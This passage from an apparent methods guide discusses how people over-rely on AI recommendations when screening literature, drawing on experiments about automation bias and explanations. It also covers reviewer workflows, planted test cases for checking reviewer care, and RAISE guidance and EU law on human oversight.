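The experiment closest to literature screening is *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), in which 977 people judged abstracts. Some saw that an AI recommended the abstract, some saw that it disapproved, and the rest saw neither. The AI's opinion consistently biased decisions among Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. The journal's prestige had much less effect, though a prestigious name led people to include more irrelevant abstracts. A team could therefore also hide the journal's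 name in the first step.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what written reasons add to a bare recommendation, run with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 health proposals against a list of criteria. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and its reasons. Those who saw a recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who worked alone. On subjective criteria, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. On criteria they could check against facts, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts were affected as much as non-experts.

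The group's second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions from the experiment. People with either kind of AI help decided better than people without it, but adding reasons made them follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the reasons "substantially" increased the number of rejected proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

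The second paper attributes the compliance to reasons that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. This is another argument against rerunning a model until its reply is consistent, because a wrong exclusion may then be more convincing to later readers.

MIT Solve now uses AI to help screen its applications. It reports that the tool halved screening time in 2025, when Solve received more than 2,900 applications, and that novice reviewers benefited most. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual but promising ideas.

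A wrong suggestion can mislead people even without a rationale, so hiding only the rationale is not enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

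### When reasons help people catch errors

In other experiments, people did better when they saw the model's reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right on 62.5% of the questions it got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. For those who also saw its explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with the explanation.

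*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. A control group had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column of the table covers cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy over no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
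|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Better advice may explain part of it, since GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly in that format and 75% in the first format. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant when they compared only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. Still, the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often when they saw step-by-step reasons than when they saw almost no reasons.

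The results probably differ because some people could check the reasons and others could not. The radiologists could see the images, and an LSAT question contains the text needed to answer it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately studied people who could not check. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

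| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Showing people reasons for the answer mostly led them to accept more answers, right or wrong. Showing reasons for and against the answer was the only format that noticeably lowered the share of wrong answers they accepted. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58% and 47% could be chance.

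*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" help, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options. Participants had to match illegal online content to the right legal provision. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell less overall with evaluative help, but people still removed too much content when the AI's advice was too broad. When the AI was right, people decided faster with conventional explanations. The radiologists' results with five diagnoses illustrate that listing alternatives is not enough by itself.

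*Trusting the Tool* cites research with a similar pattern, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone. In screening, how easy a reason is to check depends on the criterion. If the model quotes "participants were aged 15 to 17", a reviewer can check the reason in seconds. If it argues that a paper is not "mainly" about time pressure, the reviewer has to make that judgement from scratch, and may accept a fluent argument instead. Reasons about factual criteria are therefore safer to show early, if they come with a quotation.

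No experiment seems to have compared the two orders directly on abstracts. A reviewer who decides first may also become committed to that decision and ignore a sound correction. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which measures against over-reliance worked but did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

### Using the model's reply to correct oversights

The model's reply can still be useful in the third step. In the software engineering reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues describe, people corrected some of their own mistakes after reading a model's reasons, mostly relevant papers they had missed. Wrongly changing "exclude" to "include" does little harm. Wrongly changing "include" to "exclude" is riskier, and reasons did harm in this direction in the MIT Solve experiment.

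The team should therefore let one reviewer change "exclude" to "include", but require a second person to agree before "include" becomes "exclude". For flagged exclusions, the failed check is often the most useful information. A reviewer who has excluded a trial may reconsider after learning that the model's own answers satisfied the formula, or that in another run the model included the trial and quoted six months of follow-up. A visible contradiction may also make a wrong exclusion less persuasive. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

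### One reviewer or two

One reviewer is enough for most of the insomnia team's 700 flagged exclusions, because a second would have to read almost as many records to find the few relevant papers the first missed. In the gaze review, the lead reviewer and the team of assistants each kept about 82% to 83% of the records known to be relevant. At that rate, one person reading the 700 exclusions would keep 30 of the 36 relevant papers. If that person also kept 5% of the irrelevant records, the remaining 637 records would contain six relevant papers, or 0.9%, which is below the 2% threshold for reading an exclusion.

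Two people should judge exclusions that rest on an unclear term, because the result may depend on who reads the record. If they disagree about an abstract, the record can stay in until someone reads the full text. Cochrane's standards require at least two people to judge eligibility independently, though a second reader for titles and abstracts is desirable, not mandatory.

At the full-text stage, the two reviewers discuss any disagreement, and if they cannot settle it, a third person decides. This person should also read the paper before seeing either opinion. If the dispute is about what a criterion means, the whole team should settle it. The case is in the queue because the model's reply failed a check, so the model should not count as one of the two reviewers.

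### Long queues with few errors

A reviewer could exclude all 700 flagged records without reading them and still be right 95% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a warning system. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip their own checks. In this queue, ignoring the flag and trusting the model both leave the record excluded.

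Shortening the queue may therefore improve decisions as well as save time. Suppose that a pilot lets the team estimate how many errors each check will find among the 700 records, and that no record fails more than one check.

| Failed check | Records | Relevant papers | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision contradicts the formula | 150 | 20 | 13.3% |
| Required quotation missing or not in the abstract | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
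| Another wording gives the opposite decision | 350 | 4 | 1.1% |

The last check falls below the 2% bar. Without it, the queue would shrink to 350 records, about nine hours of reading, and one record in eleven would be relevant instead of one in nineteen. Four relevant papers would never reach the reviewers, but the reviewers might miss fewer of the other 32. The team should decide whether to drop the check after the pilot and before the main screening, using a bar fixed in advance, because tired reviewers will want to drop whichever check gives them the most work.

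Reviewers also need to know these rates. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes a survey of people who produce reviews and guidelines, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. They often abandoned the tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed. A reviewer who knows that one flagged record in eleven is relevant has a reason to keep reading after ten irrelevant ones.

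### Testing reviewers with planted cases

To check whether its reviewers are careful, the team can plant in the queue records whose correct decision it already knows. Agreement with the model does not show care, since a reviewer who approves everything agrees perfectly. Good candidates are papers from earlier reviews that clearly meet the criteria but that the model excluded when the team ran it on them, because each comes with a realistic wrong reply. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones.

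The program stores the decisions reviewers make before and after they see the model's reply, so the planted cases measure two different weaknesses. The table gives invented results for three reviewers who each received 30 relevant planted papers.

| Reviewer | Kept before seeing the reply | Kept after seeing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 26 |
| B | 27 | 20 |
| C | 19 | 19 |

Reviewer B judges papers well alone but defers to the model's decisions, so the team should stop showing B the model's reasons for exclusion. Reviewer C overlooks papers even when the model has no influence, and needs training, clearer criteria or shorter sessions. Thirty cases give only a rough estimate, because a result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 74% to 97%. The team should also plant some irrelevant records, or a reviewer could score perfectly by keeping everything.

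Planted cases must resemble the real cases in the queue. If their abstracts all report every fact clearly, reviewers will do better on them than on abstracts that leave out the participants' age. Adding 30 relevant and 30 irrelevant papers to the original 700 records would also raise the share of relevant records from 5.1% to 8.7%, which might keep reviewers more alert. The team removes the planted cases before counting the review's results.

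### Guidance and law on human review

For literature screening, the main guidance is RAISE, or Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. Cochrane supports it in a joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, three other organisations that set standards for reviews. Under the statement, the people who write a review remain responsible for it, including the choice to use AI. They should use AI with human oversight, be able to show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review, and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements, such as a decision to exclude a paper.

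European law adds duties when a system makes or supports certain decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

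The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for these uses. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the delay is 16 months and that the human-oversight duties did not change.

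Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

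Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to automated rejections if a manager approves them all without reading them. European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. Evidence that reviewers nearly always follow a model could therefore affect whether Article 22 applies to a hiring or lending decision.

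| Text | Screening papers | Screening job applicants | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE and the joint position statement | applies, as guidance | does not apply | no legal date |
| AI Act, Article 14 | does not apply | applies | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | does not apply | applies if the decision is solely automated | 25 May 2018 |

Ordinary literature screening is not one of the uses in Annex III. The records contain authors' names, which are personal data, but leaving a paper out of a review does not normally have a legal or similarly significant effect on its author. A review team therefore has to arrange human review because its methods require it, and it would not be penalised under either article for doing so badly.

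### Turning rulings into clearer criteria

Each adjudicated case can help the team decide later ones if they log the ruling, the reason for it, the criterion in question and the version of the criteria in use. When reviewers reach opposite rulings on the same point, or repeatedly have to explain the same term, the criterion needs new wording. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend that criteria define their key terms, state what falls inside and outside them, and describe cases that nearly qualify. The team can draw such cases from the adjudicated records. New wording may not fix the model's errors, though, as the earlier attempt to edit the criteria of seven reviews showed.

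Suppose the insomnia team, after several disputes over four-week trials, changes IC3 to "at least 28 days of follow-up after the final session". If it applies the new wording only to unscreened records, two identical trials may receive different decisions because one came earlier in the list. The team therefore has to recheck its earlier decisions. The new wording is looser for anyone who had read "one month" as 30 days, so it mainly affects exclusions, whereas a stricter wording would mainly affect inclusions.

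Stored criterion-level answers can narrow the search. If 1,400 of the 9,200 excluded records have a "no" on IC3 but only 300 of them fail IC3 alone, the new wording should affect only those 300. This assumes the model's other answers are right, so it is safer to rerun the model on all the exclusions and have people read the 300 and every other record whose decision changes. People must also recheck their own earlier rulings on IC3, because rerunning the model does not correct those.

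Changing the criteria midway can also bias the review. By then, the reviewers have read many abstracts and know which trials reported a benefit, so they may prefer the wording that keeps those trials. Whoever proposes the new wording should describe the disputed cases to the team without their results, and the published review should give the date of the change and the reason. The team then has to repeat its test with planted cases and its audit of unflagged exclusions, since the earlier error rates were measured under the old criteria.
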